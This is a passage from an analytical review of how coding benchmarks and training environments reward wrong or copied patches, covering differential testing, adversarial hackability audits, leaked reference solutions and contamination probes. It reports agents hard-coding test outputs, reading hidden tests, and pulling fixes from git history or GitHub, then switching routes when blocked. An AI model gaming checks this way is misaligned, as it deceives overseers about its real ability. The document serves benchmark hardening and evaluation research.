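A wrong patch can pass the tests if it violates a requirement in the prompt that the tests don't check. A patch can also differ from the reference solution in ways the prompt leaves open, such as who pays the spare cent when a bill doesn't divide evenly, and these differences are harmless. Differential testing, which compares the patch's behavior with the reference solution's, finds both kinds of difference but doesn't distinguish them. The reference solution can also fail to do what the prompt asks. Rajan found 15 patches that followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did.

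Even people often can't classify the differences. In the PatchDiff study, reviewers checked 77 of the 260 suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. If the sample is representative, at least 8.5% of the 877 patches were wrong, and as many as 28% if all the uncertain ones were wrong too. These figures leave out wrong patches that only the developers' tests caught.

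### Rajan's audit of benchmarks and training data

The November 2026 version of Rajan's paper begins with 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, a language model tries to write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The model receives the issue, the fail-to-pass tests, the first 30 lines of the reference solution and an instruction not to reproduce that solution. A task counts as hackable if at least one patch passes its tests but behaves differently from the reference solution.

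| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on a case the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference solution, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacking model as much as on the tests. Some accepted patches were blatant hacks, such as one that returned the test's expected value for every input of a certain type, while others were borderline. Rajan read the weaker model's patches and would call only eight tasks (16.3% of the 49) clearly hackable, out of the 11 counted as hackable for that model.

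Checking the patches against the reference solution also removed false alarms. Three further tasks had seemed hackable to the weaker model, but the only patches that passed were the reference fix. When Rajan withheld the reference solution from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. The model may have memorized these fixes in training, or the shortest passing patch may be the correct one when a bug needs only a small change.

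An attack shows what a verifier would accept, which may differ from what agents normally submit. Rajan found that 134 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard solved the tasks found hackable in one attack run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because the tasks a model can hack also tend to be ones that agents can pass anyway. After Rajan accounted for this, the effect was not significant for a single attack run, but a modest effect appeared across all three runs combined (*p* = 0.014).

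The most useful part of the audit concerns patches that agents submitted without any instruction to cheat. Rajan ran 873 patches from the SWE-smith attempts that had passed their tests and served as training data. All of them differed in text from the reference solution:

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
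| Judged wrong by a language model | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169 patches in the middle row, the model classified 91 as harmless, mostly because the differences were in ordering, formatting or random draws, and 18 as unclear. The 60 it classified as wrong included one that made a syntax highlighter load only 400 of its 589 language definitions. A second model, which didn't have the first one's verdicts, classified 56 of the same 60 as wrong, along with 32 others. The share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

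Rajan found lower rates in two other training sets: 5.4% among the patches checked from *R2E-Gym* (2025) and 2.3% in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. For two of the nine wrong patches from the Nvidia set, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could earn the reward without addressing the issue.

All of these rates are quite uncertain. The 49 benchmark tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the 12 repositories behind the 873 patches weren't a random sample either. No person labelled any of the training data, and models from one company wrote the probing scripts and gave the verdicts. A handful of inputs can also miss a fault. I therefore trust the general finding, that training sets contain a few percent of wrong but rewarded patches, more than the exact figures.

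Rajan also attacked *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision that repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* defines a valid task as one that passes every solution satisfying the instruction and fails every other. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 100 sampled tasks twice, once seeing only what an agent would see and once after reading the tests. It found a confirmed hack for 23 tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another 35 tasks accepted a patch that Rajan's checks could neither confirm as correct nor prove wrong, so the true number of hackable tasks could be well above 23.

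### Two very different figures for DeepSWE

DeepSWE should be less likely to accept wrong solutions, because engineers wrote its verifiers by hand to check behaviour. Yao and colleagues nevertheless reject 43.5% of the passing attempts they examined, while Rajan confirms that 0.9% of passing patches are wrong.

In TestJack, an agent lists the prompt's requirements, looks for any that a patch seems to violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. The reference solution must pass the test and the patch must fail it. A second agent then judges from the prompt alone whether the test checks something the prompt requires. TestJack rejects the patch if the second agent accepts at least one test.

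Rajan requires more evidence that a patch is wrong. The patch's output must differ from the reference solution's on a requirement stated in the instruction. Two models must then independently classify the patch as wrong, and a stricter review must confirm it.

| | Yao and colleagues | Rajan |
|---|---|---|
| Version of DeepSWE | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Passing attempts examined | 2,848 | 1,344 |
| Requirements that count | Stated or implied | Stated |
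| Needed to confirm a fault | One test that a reviewing model accepts | Two models and a stricter review |
| Confirmed as wrong | 1,240 (43.5%) | 12 (0.9%) |

The audits seem to disagree mainly about which differences matter. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches, or 40%, gave a different answer on a stated requirement. Yao and colleagues reject a similar share, although this could be a coincidence. Both models classified only 47 of these 542 patches as wrong. The final review confirmed that 12 of the 47 were wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

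Rajan's figure is best treated as a minimum because it leaves out every patch on which the two models disagreed, as well as tasks that had already been repaired or excluded, which may have had the weakest tests. One of TestJack's examples also suggests that 0.9% is too low. The task is to add a new way to store cookies in the web library HTTPX, and the prompt requires it to work wherever the library accepts cookies. Nine of 42 passing patches crash when a program supplies the new store for a single request. These nine clearly violate the prompt, and that is a lot for one task when Rajan's total is only 12.

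The figure from Yao and colleagues probably overstates how much work failed. DeepSWE's prompts are long, and a patch counts as wrong if it misses even one requirement. The tests are also debatable. A lighter version of TestJack takes each test that rejects one attempt and runs it on the other attempts at the same task. It rejected 1,822 DeepSWE attempts, only about half of which the full audit had also rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts, which they found in 29 of the 113 tasks.

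The two audits also rank the benchmarks differently. TestJack rejected fewer passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro (29.2%) and Verified (7.6%) than on DeepSWE. But when Rajan attacked DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro V2 in the same way, nine of 112 DeepSWE tasks were hackable, compared with 23 of 100 on SWE-bench Pro V2. One explanation is that DeepSWE's tests are good at catching patches that avoid the work but miss details in patches that do most of it. Accepting patches that avoid the work matters more when the tests are used as a reward, because a model can learn to avoid work, whereas missing details mainly inflates benchmark scores.

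### Adding tests without making them too strict

When someone finds a wrong patch that passes the tests, the obvious fix is to add a test that fails on that patch and passes on the reference solution. Both conditions are easy to check by running the new test, but tests that language models write for this purpose often don't meet them.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. Six failures examined from a similar run came from ordinary mistakes. For example, one test checked that a Django function decoded HTML characters, when the function is meant to encode them. The failure rate may be somewhat inflated, because on three of the 11 tasks the supposed exploit was the correct fix, so no test could reject the exploit and accept the correct fix.

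Running a test is a more reliable way to check it than asking a model whether it works. Rajan could run both patches in 61 cases where the judge had classified a test as blocking an exploit, and the judge was right in 31 of them. In one run, the judge counted seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Rajan later used newer models and kept only tests that met both conditions. This produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

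Even a test that meets both conditions can reject correct solutions. Suppose a designer runs the reference solution on a 1,001-cent bill and copies its output into a test:

```python
def test_two_spare_cents():
    assert split_bill(1001, 3) == [334, 334, 333]
```

The test accepts the reference solution and rejects the incomplete patch, but it also rejects patch B, so it is too strict. The behavioural test from the previous section would reject only the incomplete patch.

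The same thing happened in a DeepSWE task that TestJack examined. The agent adds alerts to Updo, a website monitor, so that it announces a recovery after a set number of successful checks. The reference solution resets its counter before the announcement, so it reports 0 successful checks. All seven passing attempts that Yao and colleagues audited reported 2, the number that had just occurred. The prompt doesn't specify which number is correct, but a test based on the reference solution rejected all seven attempts.

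In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such strictness is. They had 12 agent configurations write test suites for 619 tasks, then ran the suites on 82,579 patches labelled correct or incorrect by each task's official tests. The suites by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. For only 9.2% of the tasks, its suite failed on the original bug, passed on the reference solution and classified every other patch correctly, and no configuration did better by this measure.

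Some of these suites were broken, and running them on the reference solution would have exposed that. But GPT-5.6 Sol's suite met the usual standard of failing on the original bug and passing on the reference solution on 59.3% of the tasks, and it accepted every correct patch on only 28.6%. At least half of the suites that met the standard therefore rejected some correct patch. The official tests can be wrong too, although Lu and colleagues first removed tasks whose tests seemed weak or overly strict. *R2E-Gym* describes a worse but rare kind of generated test, which passes incorrect patches and fails correct ones.

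The best protection is to write each test from the prompt and use the reference solution only to check the expected result. A reviewer who sees the prompt but not the reference solution can then remove tests for anything the prompt doesn't require. TestJack does this, and the same principle applies when people write the tests.

Running each new test on patches from several different agents can also reveal an underspecified prompt. If most models fail a test because it checks something the prompt never states, Yao and colleagues treat this as a fault in the prompt and don't reject those attempts. For the Updo task, adding one sentence to the prompt about when the counter resets would remove the ambiguity. This rule can be too lenient, because models may all overlook the same obvious requirement, so someone should check the cases where it is applied.

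Collecting agents' attempts before writing the tests also helps. SWE-ABS, an earlier method that strengthens a task's tests without looking at any agent's attempt, caught only 9.9% of the attempts that TestJack's full audit rejected on three benchmarks. TestJack's cheaper version, which audits up to three attempts per task and shares the resulting tests, caught 72.4% at 15% of the full audit's cost. The comparison favours TestJack because its own full audit is the standard, but it is plausible that people can't predict most of the ways a patch will go wrong.

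### A second suite that the agent never optimises against

When an agent can run some of the tests while it works, passing them says less about the quality of its code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure how much less by giving each task two suites. The agent sees a suite that tests every required feature separately. A held-out suite, which it never sees, tests the same features in combination. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The difference between the two pass rates is

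Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out).

SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a reference solution that passes both the visible and the held-out tests. Nearly all agents score close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores vary widely. The gap between the two scores tends to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's length, though length explains only a fifth of the variation.

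In the most extreme case, where the task was to write a C compiler, the agent worked out the expected outputs of the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded it because it kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

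Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but that seems too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an incomplete program will also have a gap, even if it doesn't exploit the tests. The real compiler had a gap of ten points. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that worked separately but not together.

Showing the agent harder tests didn't reliably help. When the visible suite included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. A held-out suite is therefore still useful even after a designer improves the visible one. It can also show whether a rising reward during training reflects better code, as long as nobody uses its results to choose between attempts.

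### Attacking and repairing the verifier in turns

Designers can have a model look for weaknesses in a task before it is used. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,968 terminal tasks. Frontier models that saw only the task description could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the work.

One remedy uses three agents. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task, and a fixer changes the verifier to block whatever worked. A solver then attempts the task legitimately, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or reaches a limit. The hacker is allowed to read the verifier's code, which helps a weak model find faults that a stronger one might otherwise discover later.

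On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a stronger model that hadn't taken part in the loop succeeded in 39% of its attacks on the original verifiers and 17% of those on the repaired ones. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some of those attempts may have been wrong, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. For example, in a task about fixing a statistical model, the fixer added a check that also rejected solutions using a different but legitimate version of the calculation.

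For KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of a solver to save time. The success rate of attacks on the task they evaluated fell from 76% to 0%, but the final verifier also rejected every honest attempt. The fixer had blocked a standard function for loading custom code, which the reference solution happened not to use. After the researchers relaxed the excessive restrictions, 98% of honest attempts by the same model passed and attacks still failed.

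*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) further protects honest work by requiring each repaired verifier to accept stored legitimate solutions and a new attempt by a solver that can't see the verifier. According to Rajan, this method reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the tests. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the designer has to change the environment or drop the task.

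## Reference solutions within the agent's reach

An agent that copies the accepted fix will pass even perfect tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination, to distinguish it from training data contamination. Choosing recent bugs doesn't prevent this, because a model can look up a fix that appeared after its training ended.

Mined tasks are the most exposed because the bug fixes are already public. The task builder resets the code to the base commit, but the fixed version may remain elsewhere in the container or on the internet, and the harness or the instruction may reveal parts of it.

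### Copies inside the container

The best-known copy of the reference solution is in the repository's history. Git records commits in a store beside the code. If a builder downloads a repository today and goes back to a commit from 2022, the code files change, but the store still holds every commit up to today, including the fix. The fix may still be reachable through branches and tags, which are names for particular commits, or through the reflog, Git's local record of where those names used to point. An agent can search the stored commits for a word from the issue and read the maintainers' change.

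With artificial bugs, the answer can be in the current commit. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe how their company, General Reasoning, trained a model in 147 environments, 48 of them in software and IT, and audited the environments while training ran. In SWE-smith, the bug was an edit that nobody had committed. Git therefore still held the working code as the latest version and could show what had changed since. For the bill-splitter, the difference might look like this:

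```diff
-    return [share + 1] * spare + [share] * (people - spare)
+    return [share] * people
```

The minus sign marks the committed line, which works, and the plus sign marks the edit that introduced the bug. An agent can pass the tests by undoing the edit, without working out why the shares don't add up. Zarov and colleagues found a related mistake in the MiMo coding environment, where 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished implementation on the repository's main branch.

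Compiled and cached files are harder to notice. Python, for example, saves a compiled version of each module it loads, and deleting a function from the source file doesn't delete it from the compiled one. An installed package can also be a second copy of the project. Ye and colleagues had to remove such copies for CodeMidas. It is unclear how often agents use them.

A package released after the base commit can also contain the fix. In CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs, agents could use the internet to install libraries. CAISI searched the logs and found two of 498 tasks in which OpenAI's o3 succeeded after reading a newer version of the code it was meant to repair. It got the newer code either from GitHub or by using Python's installer to fetch the latest release.

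Newer software can help an agent even if the agent never reads its code. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The task's builders made its image after the maintainers had fixed the bug, and the image included a current copy of jq. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug with that copy, it concluded that somebody had already solved the issue and went looking for the fix.

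Hidden tests reveal less than the reference solution, but an agent that can read them can still write a patch that special-cases them. Zarov and colleagues found several environments that stored the tests where the agent could read them. In one of the runs Jain describes, the agent obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for. Agents also found the solution to a task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in a configuration file where CAISI had accidentally left it.

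### Feedback and instructions that give the answer away

The most common fault in Zarov and colleagues' environments was that some form of the reference reached the model, mostly through feedback, error messages, or extra data attached to a tool's output. This happened in 60 of the 147 environments. They had to correct 14 environments because the agent could recover a solution from stored files, repository history or the internet, or because the grader relied on something the agent could change.

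The 60 environments are not all coding tasks, so the figure is not a rate for coding benchmarks. Some leaked a complete answer, while others leaked a grading rubric or the names of hidden tests. In one coding case, the SWE-rebench V2 environment listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission, along with whether each had passed. The agent can learn what to fix from a name such as `test_no_cent_is_lost`. If it may submit again, it can also use the list to see which of its guesses worked.

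The issue can contain the fix, since users who report a bug sometimes propose a patch. The 2024 audit *SWE-bench+* found that for about a third of one early agent's passing patches, the solution was in the issue or its comments. Instructions written for a benchmark can also reveal the fix if the writer can see the reference solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the instruction for one task, from the encrypted email service Tutanota, specified the function and the block of error-handling code to change. The repaired version specifies only which error the application should raise when decryption fails.

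Reviewers can easily mistake necessary detail for a leak. In the revision of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers rejected claims of solution leakage more often than claims of any other type. They repaired 18 tasks for leakage and discarded four. Their rule was that an instruction must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution produces it. By that rule, the bill-splitter's prompt may specify that the first people in the list pay the spare cents, but it shouldn't instruct the agent to use `divmod`.

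### How the history fault came back

In 2025, a user reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents could reach later commits in the benchmark's images. The maintainers had already written code to remove those commits, but it missed some. They said the problem had affected only a few runs, although they had no automatic way to check past trajectories. Consistent with this, CAISI's search later that year found runs in which Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits, but none in which it had seen the fix for the bug it was working on.

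SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from their images and, according to Jain, cleaned them further in early 2026. These fixes didn't apply to SWE-bench Pro, which had its own images with the same fault. A user reported the fault there in 2025, but it was still causing problems the following spring.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, in which the score on SWE-bench Pro jumped about 20% over a weekend. The new score, about 64%, would have put the model ahead of much larger ones on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen in the same way. The trajectories showed the agent searching the repository's history for the relevant commit and reading it. In one, the agent described the commit as exactly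 what it needed.

Adams and colleagues don't say which training tasks taught the model to do this, or how much of the jump remained after they removed the later commits. Training could produce this habit because, if a task still contains its fix, an attempt that copies it gets the full reward, while an honest attempt at a hard bug usually gets nothing.

The team then found the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual, where some tags still led to later commits. SWE-PolyBench's published images were clean, but rebuilding them with the published code would have reintroduced the fault. Old copies can also preserve it, as happened at Cursor, which was still using SWE-bench images it had stored before the maintainers' correction.

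Datacurve compared how often different models exploited the history in SWE-bench Pro. A language model read about 90 runs per model and marked those in which the agent had passed by reading the answer. VentureBeat gives these results:

| Model | Share of runs that passed by copying the fix | Share of the model's passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | More than 12% | About 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | More than 12% | About 25% |
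| Gemini models | About 1% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | None | None |

In its talk on DeepSWE, Datacurve instead describes the 18% and 25% as the share of runs in which the model tried to recover the fix. VentureBeat's version fits the other figures better. If 12% of all runs amount to 18% of Opus 4.7's passes, the model passed about two thirds of its runs. The same calculation gives Opus 4.6 a pass rate of about half. Both rates are plausible for these models on SWE-bench Pro.

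Twelve percent of 90 runs is about 11 runs, so the true rate for either Claude model could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. The difference between the Claude and GPT models is still too large to be due to chance. But GPT models have also looked up answers. CAISI had already caught o3 doing so on the web, and Adams and colleagues mention a run in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the solution to a video game task.

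### How much looking up raises a score

Jain's study, published in June 2026, looked for fixes retrieved from either the repository's history or the web. A language model audited 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor was given the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. According to the audit, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word in 57% of the trajectories, and took the fix from the repository's history in 9%. Among successful runs, the audit classified 63% as having retrieved the fix.

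Cursor then reran the benchmark with both routes closed. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual the drops were smaller, at 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 7.5 for Composer.

Opus 4.8 seems to have often looked up fixes it didn't need. Its score of 87.1% means it solved about 637 tasks, and it retrieved the fix for 63% of those, or about 401. With both routes closed, it solved about 103 fewer tasks, roughly one for every four fixes it had retrieved. It could apparently have solved the other three without looking, either by working out the fix or by remembering it from training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar ratio. A frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them once GitHub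 was blocked, so it lost about a third.

Retrieving a reference fix inflates a benchmark score only if the model would have failed the task without it. In training, every retrieved fix matters, because the model is rewarded for looking up the answer even when it could have fixed the bug itself.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. The small drop for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence for this, since a model's score doesn't fall if it could have written the fixes it looked up. Datacurve found Opus 4.6 copying from the history in more than 12% of runs. Newer models also don't always retrieve answers more often. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with the network open, Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

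The prompt and the effort setting may explain part of the difference, because an agent that works longer has more opportunities to search. Jain notes that the model tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing both routes lowered Opus 4.8's score by between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, and by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest.

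Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding tool that includes Composer, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. Doubts about public benchmarks strengthen that recommendation. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, and Jain says Cursor no longer treats the model's ordinary score there as reliable.

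Closing access also removes legitimate help, which is a more serious problem. Cursor replaced the whole history with a single commit, which removed older commits as well as later ones. Agents could still install packages but couldn't read documentation or discussions online. Some of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost may therefore reflect missing information that a programmer would normally have. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that this loss is small, unless newer models make better use of documentation. The drop could also underestimate how much agents gained from access to fixes, because they could still have found some in newer releases on the package sites.

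SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark that blocks code-hosting sites, hides test files and refines 102 tasks, provides another before-and-after comparison. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a rival revision, reports that with leakage blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced about as many changes in each direction. The net loss of 171 tasks is larger than the 103 in Cursor's experiment, though the two studies used different restrictions.

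### Removing the answers

Most leaks have a simple repair that the designer can make before the agent starts:

| Where the answer is | Repair |
|---|---|
| Later commits | Give the agent a fresh repository with one commit |
| Uncommitted bug | Insert the bug before making that commit |
| Compiled files and caches | Delete them and rebuild from the starting code |
| Newer packages | Install versions released before the base commit |
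| Hidden tests | Copy them in only for scoring |
| Feedback and error messages | Show only what a user would see |
| Issue or instruction | Describe the behaviour, not the code |
| Public web | Restrict the network during the run |

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, describes a setup that moves the repository's original history to a hidden folder, creates a new repository with one commit, and restores the original when the tests run. Restoring it is useful because some projects read their own history, for instance to work out their version number from the latest tag. But the hidden folder is in the same container as the agent, so the agent might find it. It would be safer to keep the original history outside the container until scoring.

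The agent also loses older commits in a fresh repository, and programmers read those to learn why code looks the way it does. Epoch AI therefore removes only the history that follows the original issue. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) proposes something similar for SWE-bench Pro, which is to remove links to other copies of the repository along with all branches and tags, then create a single branch that ends at the base commit. The code files stay the same. If a model scores lower in this version than in the original container by more than its normal variation between runs, the later history must have been helping it.

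Keeping the older commits leaves more room for mistakes, as SWE-bench's maintainers discovered. When a branch is deleted, its commits stay in Git's object store until a cleanup removes them. The builder should check that the store contains no commits later than the base commit, and that no branch, tag or other ref leads to any. Replacing the history with a single new commit is simpler and is enough for most bug fixes. Keeping the older commits is worth the extra work if the task is meant to test whether the agent can learn from a project's past.

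DeepSWE's repositories are less likely to contain reference solutions, because its engineers devised new tasks instead of mining existing pull requests. In version 1.1, Datacurve still trims each repository to the base commit, because a later commit might contain an independent fix for the same problem or a redesign that makes the task easier.

Removing the feature first and then building everything from the remaining code keeps the solution out of compiled files and caches. If the builder installs the project before removing the feature, the feature still works in the installed copy. Searching the whole container for a distinctive line from the reference solution will catch many plain-text copies, but not compiled ones.

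Zarov and colleagues copy the hidden tests into a randomly named folder when the agent submits its work and delete them afterwards. Deleting them is necessary in environments where the agent can continue after a submission. They also limit the feedback to whether the submission was correct, its score and some counts. For the bill-splitter, that might be "1 of 2 tests passed". An agent that can submit as often as it likes can still learn from the counts by changing one detail at a time and watching the number. Limiting the number of submissions would prevent that.

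### Reading trajectories to find what is left

When one route to the reference solution is closed, agents tend to find another. After Zarov and colleagues cleaned the history in OpenSWE, 24 of the 66 sessions they examined fetched the repository or the pull request from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. The 24 sessions therefore received about 87% of the total reward, and training on all 66 would mostly have taught the model to search GitHub. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 sessions with a full reward got it through network fetches.

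Poolside had the same experience. Its agents moved from the history to GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, they tried package sites, web archives and another code host, though not always successfully. Adams and colleagues conclude that benchmark design alone can't solve the problem while agents have network access. That is probably right for tasks with public solutions, and many tasks need some access, if only to install software.

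Designers therefore have to keep reading trajectories after they clean the files. Zarov and colleagues did this every one to three days during training, on 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time. A program searched the logs for signs of known leaks, such as a command that reads commits beyond the starting point, a download from a code-hosting site, or feedback that resembles the reference. They also rebuilt the work of the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and checked what it did, which can expose leaks that nobody thought to search for. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

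A model can read far more trajectories than a person and may recognise an unfamiliar trick, but its verdicts need checking. Yang and colleagues had nine model judges look for cheating in ProgramBench runs, and the judges often disagreed. Jain doesn't report how often Cursor's auditor agreed with human reviewers, so the 63% is less certain than the drop in scores, which doesn't depend on the auditor. CAISI had people confirm each successful case its tool found, but still warns that the tool may have missed some.

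Auditors also need a definition of cheating, and agents should know it in advance. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-bench Pro prompts that forbids agents from using task-specific solutions or hints found online, or copying from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests on a model version especially prone to retrieving solutions, retrieval became less common but didn't stop. Adams and colleagues say the sentence is still useful because it lets the team fairly penalise an agent that ignores it.

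The restriction to task-specific material matters. In a Terminal-Bench task about reproducing an image, an agent searched for similar problems and found a small rendering program on its author's website. The program had inspired the task but wasn't a direct solution. Adams and colleagues don't outright call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is a large part of what programmers do.

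## Solutions the model met in training

A model's training data may include the fix for the bug it is asked to solve, a problem called contamination. Removing later commits and cutting off the network can't remove a fix the model has memorized. The trajectory may also look legitimate, because an agent can write a memorized fix without searching for it. Researchers therefore have to infer contamination from what the model appears to have memorized.

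### What a model can remember

An agent gets little direct help from remembering the text of an issue, since the prompt contains it. If it remembers the fix, it has the answer, and if it remembers the tests, it knows which details the verifier checks. A model can also know later facts about a project, such as a new option mentioned in a release note, without having seen the pull request.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) describe a broader kind of memory, familiarity with a whole project. They gave models only a project's name and an issue, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For popular projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and pandas, the best accuracy was between 50% and 60%. The gap remained when they left out issues that mentioned a file path.

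To test whether models remembered the fixes themselves, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix changes and had models write them again without seeing the functions' specifications. They measured what share of five-token sequences in the output matched the original (a token is a word or part of one). For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on other projects. The difference between the first two figures suggests that the model remembered particular pieces of code as well as the projects in general.

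Newer models show similar signs. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people question models about each Verified task. The questioners started with the task's ID and a small part of the issue, then revealed more each round. Every model showed clear signs of contamination on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure seems to include cases where a model only named the right file or function, which may require only familiarity with the project.

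### OpenAI's probe

In February 2026, OpenAI published an automated version of this kind of questioning. It worked as follows for each task in Verified:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests.
2. It questioned another model for up to 15 turns. It could change the system instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier replies to choose its next question.
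4. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

The models questioned were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI reports that all of them could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. It published one human-reviewed example per model, but no contamination rates.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. Given only the ID django-11099, the model closely reproduced the description and wrote out the reference solution, including the correct line numbers. The solution stops usernames from ending in a line break.

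GPT-5.2 received part of the description of django-11451, a task to stop Django from querying its database when a login has no username. From memory, the model gave the right class and method and the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition in a different place from the reference solution, which first checks whether the username arrived under another field name, such as `email`. GPT-5.2's version returns before that check, so it would reject some valid logins.

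Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that a fix had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. The model could have learned these lines from any copy of Astropy made before the fix, and an agent working on the task could read them. The example shows that the model remembered Astropy's code in detail, but it is weaker evidence that the model remembered the fix.

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. Part of the difference may be length, since a short fix is easier to reproduce from memory and also easier to guess. Deng and colleagues note that 161 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines, whereas Pro's solutions average 107 lines.

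The probe can't show by how much recall raises an agent's score. GPT-5 had the answer and 15 turns to elicit it from the model being tested, while an agent at work gets only the issue. The agent may also be able to write the fix without recalling it, just as Cursor's agents looked up many fixes they didn't need. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the solution was absent from the training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) studies cases in which a model reproduces a function's logic in different words, which a text comparison would miss. Running the same probe on tasks created after the models were trained would show how often persistent questioning leads to a "strong" rating based on good guesses.

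### When a remembered name passes a strict test

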